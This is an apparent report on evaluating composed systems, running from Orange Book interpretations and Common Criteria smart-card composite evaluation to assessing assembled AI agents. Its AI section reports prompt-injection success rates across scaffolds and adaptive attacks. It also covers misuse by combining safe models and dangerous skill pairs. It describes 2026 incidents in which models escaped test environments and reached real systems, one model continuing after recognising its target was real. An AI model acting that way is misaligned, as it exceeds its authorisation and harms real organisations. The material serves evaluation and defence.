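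One of Johnson's shortcuts could make officials miss a cascade. He allowed them to stop following a path at a *trusted absorbing node*, a previously evaluated domain that they trusted to take over responsibility for the data. In Millen's example, the attacker sends a file from A to B through the B3 system D without having to defeat D, so officials who stopped at D would not see the danger in B. Johnson's advice for doubtful cases, to treat the intermediate system as only a communication channel, is safer because officials would then continue to B.

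Johnson's method also reverses Tinto's recommendation to derive the parts from the policy, by letting officials revise the policy when the parts cannot support it at an acceptable cost. They might narrow the clearances allowed in one domain, add a guard, or merge two domains to save money. The result is a statement of the remaining risk, which an official must accept or reject. This answers the buyer's question, but the answer depends on judgement. Johnson suggested scoring the quality of each domain's evidence by factors such as the evaluators' skill and the time they spent, but he gave no formula.

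### Three later judgements

Schaefer, who had helped write the Orange Book, recalled that both Interpretations caused controversy that was sometimes divisive. He and several colleagues had opposed publishing either one because much less was known about building multilevel networks and databases than about building a single trusted operating system. In 1989 he and two co-authors published *Tea and I: an Allergy*, whose title is a pun on the initials TNI. He later called the paper a somewhat disguised counterexample to a network architecture that complied with the TNI at class A1.

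McCullough's results on connected systems support this objection, at least for networks. The objection applies less to the TDI, because the Center had restricted evaluation by parts to a narrow set of designs and refused to promise anything for other designs.

Some of Schaefer's other recollections favour the TNI. He reported that KVM/370, one of the systems the Orange Book's authors had in mind for class A1, would have received a D. It kept virtual machines apart but could not identify the users inside each one. Under the TNI, evaluators could have rated such a product for mandatory control and left the identification of users to another component. In 2004 Schaefer complained that buyers could no longer get strongly protected systems. One of his two examples of lost products was from Gemini Computers and was rated A1 as an M-component, a type that the TNI had created.

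In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, Bell (2005) reviewed the mathematical model he had helped develop, which underlies the mandatory rules. He concluded that the model and the engineering projects that accompanied it had identified security principles that still hold.

Steven Lipner worked on computer security at MITRE in the 1970s and later ran Microsoft's secure development program. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), he judged that the harm done by the whole evaluation scheme appeared to outweigh the benefits. He called mandatory security and its formal models "blind alleys" that had diverted researchers and manufacturers. He did not discuss the TNI or the TDI, but both depended on that scheme.

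Lipner's objection to the model is partly practical. The Naval Research Laboratory had found in an experiment that a military message system based on the model was almost unusable. Systems needed programs exempt from the rules, and those exemptions weakened the mathematical argument for security. Bell's conclusion may still hold, because a correct principle can be too inconvenient for most customers. But the exemptions also prevented the Center from evaluating many databases by parts.

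Schaefer and Lipner also explained the shortage of highly rated products differently. Schaefer mainly blamed slow and unpredictable evaluations, which sometimes lasted until the hardware was obsolete. Lipner blamed a lack of demand. He reported that Digital Equipment cancelled a highly secure system in 1990 because the market was too small, and that IBM gave away its B2 version of the Xenix operating system. Some of Schaefer's evidence supports Lipner, since Schaefer recalled that the Center's director and most of its office chiefs would not use the products the Center had rated.

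Integrators had few highly rated products to choose from. According to Lipner's figures, only 15 of the 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998 were at class B2 or higher, and some of those were for new versions of the same product.

### Neumann's composable architectures

Peter Neumann of SRI International had worked on Multics, one of the first operating systems designed with security in mind. In 2004 he returned to the designer's question in *Principled Assuredly Trustworthy Composable Architectures*, a report for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It covered reliability and the ability to survive attacks and failures as well as confidentiality, so it included some of the requirements that Tinto had set aside.

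Neumann attributed many failures of composition to poor requirements, badly defined interfaces and unforeseen interactions. His remedies were mostly established design principles. He recommended hiding each module's internal details behind a precise interface, separating policies from the mechanisms that enforce them, giving each program only the privileges it needs, and minimising the number of parts that have to be trustworthy.

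Under the TDI, a database that relies on an operating system can be correct only if the operating system is, but Neumann also considered designs in which one part compensates for the weakness of another. An error-correcting code can deliver accurate messages over a noisy line, and encryption can keep them secret on a tapped one. In such cases designers need to know only which faults the weaker part may have and whether the stronger part can detect or tolerate them.

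This helps a buyer who cannot replace an old product but can add protection around it. The trusted interface units that the Center had placed in front of ordinary computers worked this way. The approach fails when the weak part has to handle the secret itself, as an untrusted database does when it reads a file to answer a query.

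## Composition in the Common Criteria

In the 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their evaluation criteria into the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and later became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. Evaluators examine a *target of evaluation*, which may be all or part of a product. The vendor describes it in a *security target*, which lists the threats, the security functions and the assumptions about the operational environment, meaning everything outside the target. A *protection profile* is a reusable template of requirements for one type of product, such as databases. The *evaluation assurance levels*, which run from EAL1 for functional testing to EAL7 for formal verification, indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined the target, not how much it protects.

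Under the general model in Common Criteria (2022), every result is conditional, and evaluators do not check whether the environment is sound. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer has to check that the security target describes the buyer's own problem, that the installation meets the stated conditions, and that administrators have followed the vendor's guidance. A product listed in a catalogue of certified products may include parts that evaluators did not examine.

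When a customer connects two certified products, each becomes part of the other's environment. Each certificate then depends partly on assumptions about the other product that neither evaluation has tested.

### Structures with and without a method

The 2022 edition distinguishes three kinds of composition. In layered composition, a dependent component uses the functions of a base component, which does not use the dependent component. Network composition joins separate components over a channel, as when an application looks up its users in a directory on another machine. In embedded composition, a component such as a code library works inside a larger product, usually with nothing to keep the two separate.

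The standard has special evaluation methods only for layers. For networks it lists possible problems: the two products may control access to different kinds of object, the design of one may wrongly assume that the other protects the data it receives, or a covert channel may leak keys. An engineer who joins two certified peers has these warnings, but no counterpart to the TNI's rules for combining ratings. The omission is defensible, because those rules could miss a covert channel that no component had on its own, but it leaves the buyer with no way to derive a network's rating from those of its components.

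The layered model resembles the TDI's, but the dependent component may use functions of the base component that evaluators never examined. For example, a mail server might get the random numbers for its encryption keys from a certified operating system whose security target does not cover random numbers. The certificate may be correct and still provide no evidence that the keys are hard to guess.

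### Composed assurance packages

The standard's composition class, ACO, is for a pair of products that have each been evaluated separately or are undergoing separate evaluation. Evaluators treat the pair as a new target and concentrate on how the two products interact. According to the volume on assurance packages, also Common Criteria (2022), this is needed because assessing a dependent component on the assumption that a certified product will serve as its platform gives no formal assurance about the interactions between the two or about weaknesses that joining them may introduce.

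The pair's evaluators need to know which functions of the base component the dependent one relies on, and how the base component provides them. They also need the reports and guidance from the earlier evaluations, and an argument that the two products fit together. They then test the interfaces in use and look for vulnerabilities in the pair. Three *composed assurance packages*, or CAPs, set the amount of evidence:

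| Package | Design evidence | Interface tests | Attacker the pair must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP-A | Description of the interfaces | Basic | No level stated; evaluators review vulnerabilities |
| CAP-B | Design down to subsystems | More complete | Basic |
| CAP-C | Design down to modules | As for CAP-B | Enhanced-Basic |

The last column refers to *attack potential*, a score for the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge an attack requires. The scale continues through Moderate to High, but the packages stop at Enhanced-Basic. Evaluators of the pair receive only limited design information about the base component, so they cannot search it as thoroughly as a stronger attacker might.

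This limit follows from the purpose of the packages, which was to let a developer proceed with little help from the other firm. For CAP-A, the dependent component's developer must supply design information and test results, but the base component's developer need not take part. As a result, two products that each resist attackers with High potential can show only Enhanced-Basic resistance together. Under the TNI, two A1 components could form an A1 combination. The newer rule is more cautious and better founded, because evidence about each product, however strong, does not cover the interface between them.

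No published count seems to exist of how often vendors have used the packages, but indirect evidence suggests that use has been limited. European certification bodies reported in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) that ACO had proved unsuitable for some types of product, particularly smart cards. The standard nevertheless retains all three packages in an edition first published in April 2026. The Slovenian adoption of that edition, SIST's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), lists revised terminology and corrected mistakes as the main changes.

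### Software on a certified chip

A smart card combines a chip with an operating system and one or more applications, such as a payment program. Different companies often make these parts, and one aim was for a single evaluation of the platform to serve several applications and customers, according to *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

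European certification bodies developed *composite evaluation* for this purpose, and the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria adopted it with a slightly wider scope. The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, also recognises it. The EUCC regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines a composite product as one that is evaluated together with an underlying product that already has an EUCC certificate and provides security functions the composite product depends on.

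A composite evaluation covers the new software and the evaluated functions of the chip as one target. The resulting assurance level applies to both together, and the rules assume that the chip's own level is at least as high. Unlike a pair assessed under ACO, the card can reach any level, including resistance to High attack potential. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The chip's evaluator writes a special report for later evaluations, drawn from the full technical report, which usually contains trade secrets.
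2. The software developer receives the chip's security target and user guidance, and writes software that follows the guidance.
3. The card's evaluator checks that the software meets every requirement in the guidance. If the developer has ignored one, the developer must show that the card is still secure.
4. The evaluator tests the functions of the finished card and tries to break into it.

The chip evaluator's special report describes the chip's design, the evaluated configuration and how to confirm the relevant settings. It also lists all the attack methods considered and the results of penetration tests. If the software has to help resist an attack, the report must contain enough detail for the card's evaluator to reproduce that attack.

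Suppose a laser pulse can make a smart card's chip skip an instruction. The chip's maker cannot prevent every such fault, so it tells programmers in its guidance to check a PIN twice. The card's evaluator confirms that the software does this, then fires the laser at the finished card, because the double check did not exist when the chip was evaluated. The evaluator does not have to analyse the chip's circuits again.

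Tinto's case for evaluation by parts relied on a complete analysis of the lower layer, but a chip's evaluators may find weaknesses that the software has to compensate for. They therefore pass on a list of the problems left for the software along with their verdict, and the card's evaluator always attacks the two layers together. Composite evaluation saves less work than evaluation by parts was meant to, but it can be used even when the lower layer has weaknesses.

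The Joint Interpretation Library's rules also restrict the special report to the card's evaluator and its certification body, so neither the software developer nor the company paying for the evaluation receives it. The chip's maker decides whether to allow delivery of the report and controls any further exchange between the two evaluators. The confidential material passes only between evaluators, which removes the obstacle that Tinto had described for database companies.

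### When the evidence expires

A chip's design may stay the same for years while attacks on it improve. The Joint Interpretation Library therefore allows reuse of the chip evaluator's special report for at most 18 months. The card's evaluator must submit the full results of the vulnerability analysis and penetration tests within that time. The chip's certificate must also be valid, but the 18-month limit applies only to the report.

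When evaluators assess a card in stages, the oldest report determines the deadline. Suppose a chip's report dates from January 2025 and the report on its operating system from January 2026. The evaluator of an application that runs on both has until July 2026, because the newer report does not extend the deadline set by the chip's report.

The certification body can demand a new assessment sooner if someone discovers a major new attack. When a report is out of date, the chip's evaluators can renew the vulnerability analysis and penetration tests without repeating the whole evaluation, or their certification body may confirm that the old results still stand. Applicants under EUCC must check ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (latest version 16 December 2025) for any time limit.

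The TNI's combination rules had no similar provision. An engineer could combine a new component with one evaluated years earlier, and the age of the older evidence did not affect the result.

### Why the method became routine for smart cards

Composite evaluation is now routine in smart-card certification, and European standards bodies are building on it. In a draft standard for card applications, *Cybersecurity requirements for smartcards or similar devices, including secure elements*, composite evaluation is expected to take place under EUCC. Another draft, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), uses existing protection profiles for chips and similar platforms to show compliance with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, and identifies gaps that further requirements must fill.

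The kind of interface probably matters more to this success than the number of layers, since a card may have three layers and a database on an operating system has only two. According to the Common Criteria, almost all of a chip's instructions generally belong to its evaluated security functions, so the software rarely depends on something that evaluators overlooked. An operating system offers far more services, and its security target may leave many of them out.

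It also helps that only a few companies make secure chips, because evaluators can reuse each chip's results for many cards. The major operating systems also come from only a few companies, though, and they run even more applications. Having few suppliers makes cooperation easier, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to cooperate.

Shared attack methods are a better explanation. European certification bodies maintain one document that describes attacks on smart cards and another that explains how to rate their difficulty. When a chip's evaluator reports that an attack failed, the card's evaluator knows what that result means. The documents also help determine whether an old report is still current. Without them, the card's evaluator would find it hard to judge how thoroughly the chip had been tested, and might have to repeat the tests.

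The controlled exchange of evidence seems to be the most important technical factor. ACO and composite evaluation both deal with layers and belong to the same standard, but ACO was designed to need little from the base component's developer and stops at Enhanced-Basic. Composite evaluation requires that developer's cooperation and has no such limit. The comparison is imperfect because card makers were already using composite evaluation before the Common Criteria adopted it.

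Chip makers also need a reason to share their evaluators' findings. The Common Criteria gives payment and digital signatures as examples of uses that require high assurance. A card maker that needs a certificate for such a use is unlikely to buy a chip whose maker withholds the evidence. The market for highly rated computers that Lipner described had no comparable pressure. GlobalPlatform, an industry body, has also defined a way to reuse results between the Common Criteria and the separate scheme run by EMVCo, the payment card consortium.

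These conditions may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO 2022) argues that cloud systems, connected factories and cars are now so complex that they can be certified as a whole only by assembling certified components. Many of those components are peers on a network, and the Common Criteria has no special method for peers.

### A database on another company's operating system

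Databases are a harder case, although the Common Criteria illustrates layers with an application on an operating system, the arrangement that the TDI addressed.

The DBMS-iTC, a group of vendors, government agencies and testing laboratories, maintains the current protection profile for databases. Its *Evaluation Activities for the collaborative Protection Profile for Database Management Systems* (2023), which accompanies version 3 of the Common Criteria, gives instructions to evaluators. The listed requirements cover audit, login, discretionary access control, the removal of old data and the management of security settings, but not mandatory access control. The level of scrutiny corresponds to EAL2, with additional requirements for correcting flaws after release.

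Evaluators must test every access rule at least once, but need not test every combination. They log in as an administrator and change security settings, then log in without the necessary privileges and confirm that the database refuses the same operations. They also analyse vulnerabilities. The group's own suggestions list only one attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. The smart-card industry's list is much longer. SQL injection also targets the database rather than the operating system beneath it.

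The assurance requirements include nothing from ACO or from composite evaluation, so the database does not need a joint evaluation with its host. A vendor could include the operating system in the target, but vendors normally include only the database software. The operating system is then part of the environment, which evaluators assume is sound. They test the database on an actual operating system, which might reveal an obvious incompatibility, but they do not try to establish whether the operating system can protect the database.

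The database's certificate therefore supports a conditional claim, that if the host satisfies a set of assumptions E, the database enforces its policy P. Suppose the operating system also has a certificate, which supports a claim Q about its own functions. The buyer can conclude that the installed pair enforces P only if Q holds for the system as installed and guarantees everything in E. This can fail in several ways:

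- The database may rely on a function that the operating system's evaluators did not examine.
- The customer may have changed a setting that the operating system's certificate assumed.
- The database's installer may have altered the operating system.

Even a correct database can leak its contents through the operating system it runs on. Suppose the database overwrites deleted records in its own files, and evaluators confirm that it does. When memory runs short, the operating system copies part of the database's memory, including some of those records, to another area of the disk. A maintenance program can then read them. The database still meets its security target, and if the operating system's security target does not cover that area of the disk, both certificates remain accurate.

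A buyer learns less about the installed pair from a database certificate of this kind than from a rating under the TDI, which covered the complete system. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can certify the database alone and leave the joint examination to the buyer. The security target does state the assumptions, but a buyer who sees two certificates and does not read the assumptions may easily overestimate what was evaluated.

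The technical limits of ACO do not explain why vendors leave out the joint examination, since the database profile requires resistance only to Basic attack potential, which CAP-B covers. The 2022 edition also has a partial answer to the old dispute over balanced assurance. It allows a *multi-assurance* evaluation, in which different security functions of one target may have different assurance requirements and the certificate can show the difference. The whole target must still meet a common set of requirements, and the weaker requirements must not undermine the stronger ones.

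The more likely obstacle is that nobody sells the database and operating system as one product. A card maker delivers the chip and software as one object, and its customers want a certificate for that object. A database company sells a program that customers install on various operating systems, whose makers update them on their own schedules. A certificate for one version of the database on one version of Linux would be expensive, would help only some customers, and might no longer match their machines after the next update.

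## What separate assessments show about an assembled AI agent

A buyer with one certificate for a database and another for its operating system still has to work out what they show about the pair. Someone who deploys an AI agent has the same problem with more parts. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as reading files, running code or sending messages. Suppose an office uses one to answer routine email. The agent has the following parts:

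- The *model* takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools.
- The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts, runs the control loop and carries out the model's requests.
- *Tools* are programs the agent can call, such as a calendar. A *tool server* offers tools over a connection, and often belongs to another company.
- *Memory* holds notes from earlier work, which the scaffold puts into later prompts.
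- *Filters* check the text going into or out of the model and block some of it, such as requests for help with a cyberattack.
- *Permissions* determine which files, accounts and actions the agent may use, and when a person must approve.

Researchers define the scaffold differently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) defines it as the prompts, tools and control logic, while *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also includes stored state and permissions. Two experiments on "the effect of the scaffold" may therefore have changed different things.

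### Who assesses which part

Developers test their models before release and publish the results in system cards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one kind of test, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Outside firms such as Irregular supply some of the test environments and help run the tests. In the runs Anthropic describes, the models had their safety training but not the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, because the aim was to measure what the model itself could do. Such results apply to a model in a test scaffold, not to the product that customers use.

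Independent researchers often test a model and a scaffold together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* discarded the results from one scaffold after analysis of the agent's logs revealed a data leak. The scores alone would have given a false impression of the models.

Tools receive different kinds of checks, if any. Some agents can install *skills*, packages that add instructions and abilities, and automated scanners check each skill for anything dangerous. Many agents reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from 2024. The protocol sets the format of messages, including those in which a server describes its tools in ordinary language, but it provides no check that a tool does what its description says.

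*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents as finished products. It records information about their legal terms, capabilities, autonomy, interaction with other systems, evaluation and safety. It is a useful directory, but it doesn't rate the agents.

The office may therefore have a system card for the model, a score for the same model in someone else's scaffold, and a scan of each skill. None of them covers the agent with the office's own files and permissions.

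### How the European Union divides the duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system built on it, which requires further components, such as a user interface. The model's provider must give system builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. If the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test it against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

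A system's provider has extensive duties only if the system is high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants. That provider must manage the system's risks, make it accurate and resistant to attack, and have the whole system assessed before putting it on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The provider also needs written agreements with component suppliers about the information and access they will give, although suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

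The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act therefore requires evidence about models but not yet about high-risk agents built on them. The office's email agent would probably not count as high-risk even after those dates.

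The division resembles composite evaluation of smart cards, except that the information goes to the system's builder instead of an independent evaluator, and that the model's provider may protect its trade secrets.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

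These two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. But when both scaffolds used the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so the scaffold accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning switched off, the scores were 35.2 and 96.7 per cent.

ARC Prize publishes both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through one simple interface, and the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Mixing the two results leads to unfair comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's score on that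 harness, 62.7 per cent.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once the scaffold retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the company's explanation.

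Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another wrote a plan and then executed it, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 when those runs counted as wrong. The alternating scaffold had a different set of tools, so the control loop may not explain the whole gap.

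Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions. This did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, so an assessor can't assume that the problem will shrink as models improve.

Public leaderboards suggest that the effect is common, though they are weaker evidence. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses submissions to SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software. The typical gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. But scores for the same scaffold and model typically varied by 5.4 points when submitted on different dates.

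Whether a ranking of models holds under another scaffold depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely the rankings from different scaffolds agree. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which is good, but only 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing.

### Safety results for the same model

Safety results can depend on the scaffold too, although researchers disagree about how much. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, correct refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. Two of the scaffolds, one that let the model reason in steps and one that added a critic, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which is within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided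 in advance to treat as equivalent.

A third scaffold, which split each question into smaller ones and combined the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It often left the multiple-choice options out of the smaller questions, so the model was no longer answering the question in the test. Like the mismatched sensitivity labels in the TNI's example, this fault lay in what one part passed to another.

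The average also hid large differences. On the sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone who knew Llama 4's direct score and the scaffold's average effect would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

Gringras's main experiment used questions and answers, without access to real files or accounts. Bai and colleagues tested agents that were under attack. Each of their 128 cases gave the agent an ordinary task and hid a harmful instruction in something it would read, such as a message or a configuration file. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with the four models that they tested in all three scaffolds:

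| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. The safest model was GLM-5.2 in Nanobot but MiniMax M3 in the other two. Bai and colleagues used an AI model to judge the runs, and its verdicts matched fixed checks in 89.7 per cent of a sample. The verdicts therefore contain some error, but probably not enough to create a fourfold difference.

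*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The share of runs that broke a safety requirement varied between combinations of model and scaffold. The choice of model explained 75.5 per cent of that variation, and the choice of scaffold only 4.7 per cent.

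The model accounts for about 66 per cent of the variation in the table above by the same calculation, the scaffold for 18.5 per cent and the particular pairing for 15.5 per cent. The model matters most in both experiments, but the scaffold matters much more in Bai and colleagues' experiment than in the other.

The most likely reason is that Bai and colleagues included an attack in every case, whereas many of the failures Koc and colleagues counted were omissions. In one task, 422 of 531 answers failed to keep a child's school pickup covered, and not mentioning the pickup counted as a failure. A scaffold has little influence on whether a model overlooks such a detail, but it determines how untrusted text reaches the model and what the model can do next. Bai and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to an agent that reads strangers' email.

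A limited scaffold can also make a model look safer than it is. In *ClawsBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in the Claude Code scaffold. Without extra skills and prompts, it completed 10 per cent of ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 1 per cent of safety tests. With them, it completed 61 per cent and acted unsafely in 13 per cent. The figures have wide margins of error, but the pattern recalls Fine's warning that a system that does nothing violates no safety property. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for GPT-5.4, which completed more tasks in the Codex scaffold than in OpenClaw but was less safe because it took many more actions.

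### Combinations of safe parts

Two models that are each safe alone can also be dangerous together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The attacker splits a harmful task into steps, giving the difficult but innocent-looking ones to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but harmful ones to a weak model that does not refuse. The combination produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either model alone.

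The strong model does not have to produce anything harmful, so testing it alone would not reveal its part in the result. This resembles cascading, but officials could look for cascades because they knew which systems they were connecting. Here the attacker chooses the models, and their developers may never learn that anyone has combined them.

Later researchers have looked for similar dangers inside a single agent. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives the example of one skill that can read files but not use the network and another that can use the network but not read files. Each passes a scan that forbids a skill from doing both, but an agent with both skills can read a private file and send it out.

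The researchers' scanner flagged 22.25 per cent of 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills. People checked a sample of the warnings and upheld only about 18 per cent of them. If that rate held for all the flagged pairs, about 4 per cent of all pairs would be dangerous. An agent with 20 randomly chosen skills, which form 190 pairs, would then have seven or eight dangerous pairs on average.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point that when a forbidden result requires two abilities together, two agents that can't reach it alone may reach it jointly. So it isn't enough for each component to lack a forbidden combination of abilities. The paper also concludes that no architecture that validates its components separately has a formal guarantee of safety, however well designed the components are. That conclusion is too strong, because McCullough proved that connected systems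 keep restrictiveness if each has it, so separate checks can guarantee some properties. A designer can also apply the rule to the whole set of skills, as the scanner did, without examining the inside of any skill again.

### The 2026 evaluation incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own just over a week later. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations, three in total.

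Anthropic wrote a prompt telling the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied did have internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between them, neither company knew about the mismatch. When the models looked for their fictional targets, they reached real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

The failure came from combining the prompt with the environment. The prompt would have been harmless in a sealed environment, and Anthropic thought that a prompt listing the permitted targets would probably have kept the models off the internet. The prompt relied on the environment meeting a condition, much as a TNI rating could rely on a channel meeting one, but nobody checked that condition the way an accreditor would have.

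One incident also involved systems that nobody had meant to include in the test. A model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them was a security company's scanner, which installed packages from the registry automatically.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the scaffold and operations than of the model's alignment. This describes how the incidents began better than how they continued. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real but did not stop, whereas an internal research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. The mismatch exposed real systems to the models, but the harm that followed depended partly on the model. Anthropic cautioned that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

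Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. If so, a test of the public product would not have predicted what the same model did without the filters.

In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the models broke through the isolation, so describing the environment accurately in the prompt would not have been enough to secure it.

### Where the Interpretations' premises fail

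The TDI assumes that every part has a specification evaluators can judge it against. Ordinary tools and the code that checks permissions can meet this condition. A developer can describe how a model should behave, but no document specifies what it will produce for every input. Scaffold developers therefore can't list the properties they need from the model and find an argument that it has each one.

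**The evidence about a model is statistical.** It is mainly the model's failure rate in a set of tests, and that rate can rise sharply when an attacker adapts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes tests of seven agents on 1,024 browsing tasks. Fixed prompt injections succeeded in 0.49 to 4 per cent of the tasks. Revising the attack after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, raised the success rate to between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent.

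The attack success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49 per cent under the fixed attack to 65.23 per cent under the adaptive attack. Repeating the fixed attack 64 times would have succeeded at most about 27 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than GPT-5.5 under the fixed attack, at 2.05 per cent, but much better under the adaptive attack, at 30.66 per cent.

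**The interface mixes data with instructions.** In the TDI's example, the database stays correct whatever the mail server sends it. But a model receives the user's request and the text of a stranger's email through the same channel, and may follow an instruction in either. If the agent's security depends on the model ignoring instructions in emails, anyone who can email the agent can affect whether it stays secure.

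*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies three features of an agent's design that can make its model more vulnerable: the scaffold puts the user's goal into the system prompt, the model produces actions over several steps, and it observes web pages as it works. Testing the model alone leaves out these conditions.

The TDI also required each layer to protect its own code and data from the layers above. Some agents can change their scaffold's settings, which is like a database being able to rewrite the operating system's access rules. In Bai and colleagues' tests, attacks on configuration had the highest average success rate in all three scaffolds. In these attacks, a harmful instruction could get the agent to weaken a security setting during a setup task the user had authorised.

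**Parts can change without notice.** An Orange Book rating applied to a single release, but many AI models run on their provider's computers, and users can't always keep using the same version. Starace could not do so with a preview version of Google's Gemini. Gringras had to exclude 2,000 answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. The operator of a tool server can also change what a tool does without changing its name.

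Changes to the scaffold have the same effect. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied risks within one part of a scaffold and have neglected how separately validated parts interact as they change. A memory update and a new skill might each be safe alone, but together they might let the agent follow a harmful note as an instruction when previously it could only store the note.

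### Testing the whole agent

The simplest solution is to test the assembled agent instead of inferring its behaviour from its parts. The Center's evaluators tested a computer from a single manufacturer as a whole in this way. Gringras concludes that testing each configuration is a minimum requirement, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends treating the scaffold as part of the system when evaluating what people will use.

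Testing the assembled agent as a whole works well for a company that sells one fixed agent. The test can reveal a missing answer option, a wrong belief about internet access or a dangerous pair of skills, even if nobody predicted the problem. But it gives only statistical evidence, and only about the situations it covers.

The cost of testing an agent depends heavily on the test. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to obtain Astra's score of 62.7 per cent. Koc and colleagues' tasks cost roughly 40 cents a run on average, excluding grading, so testing one agent on all 100 tasks three times would cost about $120. But Koc and colleagues needed 53,100 runs to cover 59 combinations of model and scaffold at three levels of reasoning effort, and they tested each combination with only the scaffold's default tools.

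Suppose the office can switch each of 20 optional tools on or off. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of tools, and testing them all at $120 each would cost about $126 million for one model in one scaffold. Testing only the 190 pairs would cost about $23,000 but could miss a danger that arises only when three tools are combined. Tests against attackers who adapt would multiply the number of runs.

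The office can avoid most of this work by allowing only a few configurations and testing those. It then has to keep the model, tools and permissions fixed, or repeat the tests whenever one of them changes. To install an update without repeating all the tests, it needs a reason to believe the old results still apply.

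## Rules and enforcement around an untrusted model

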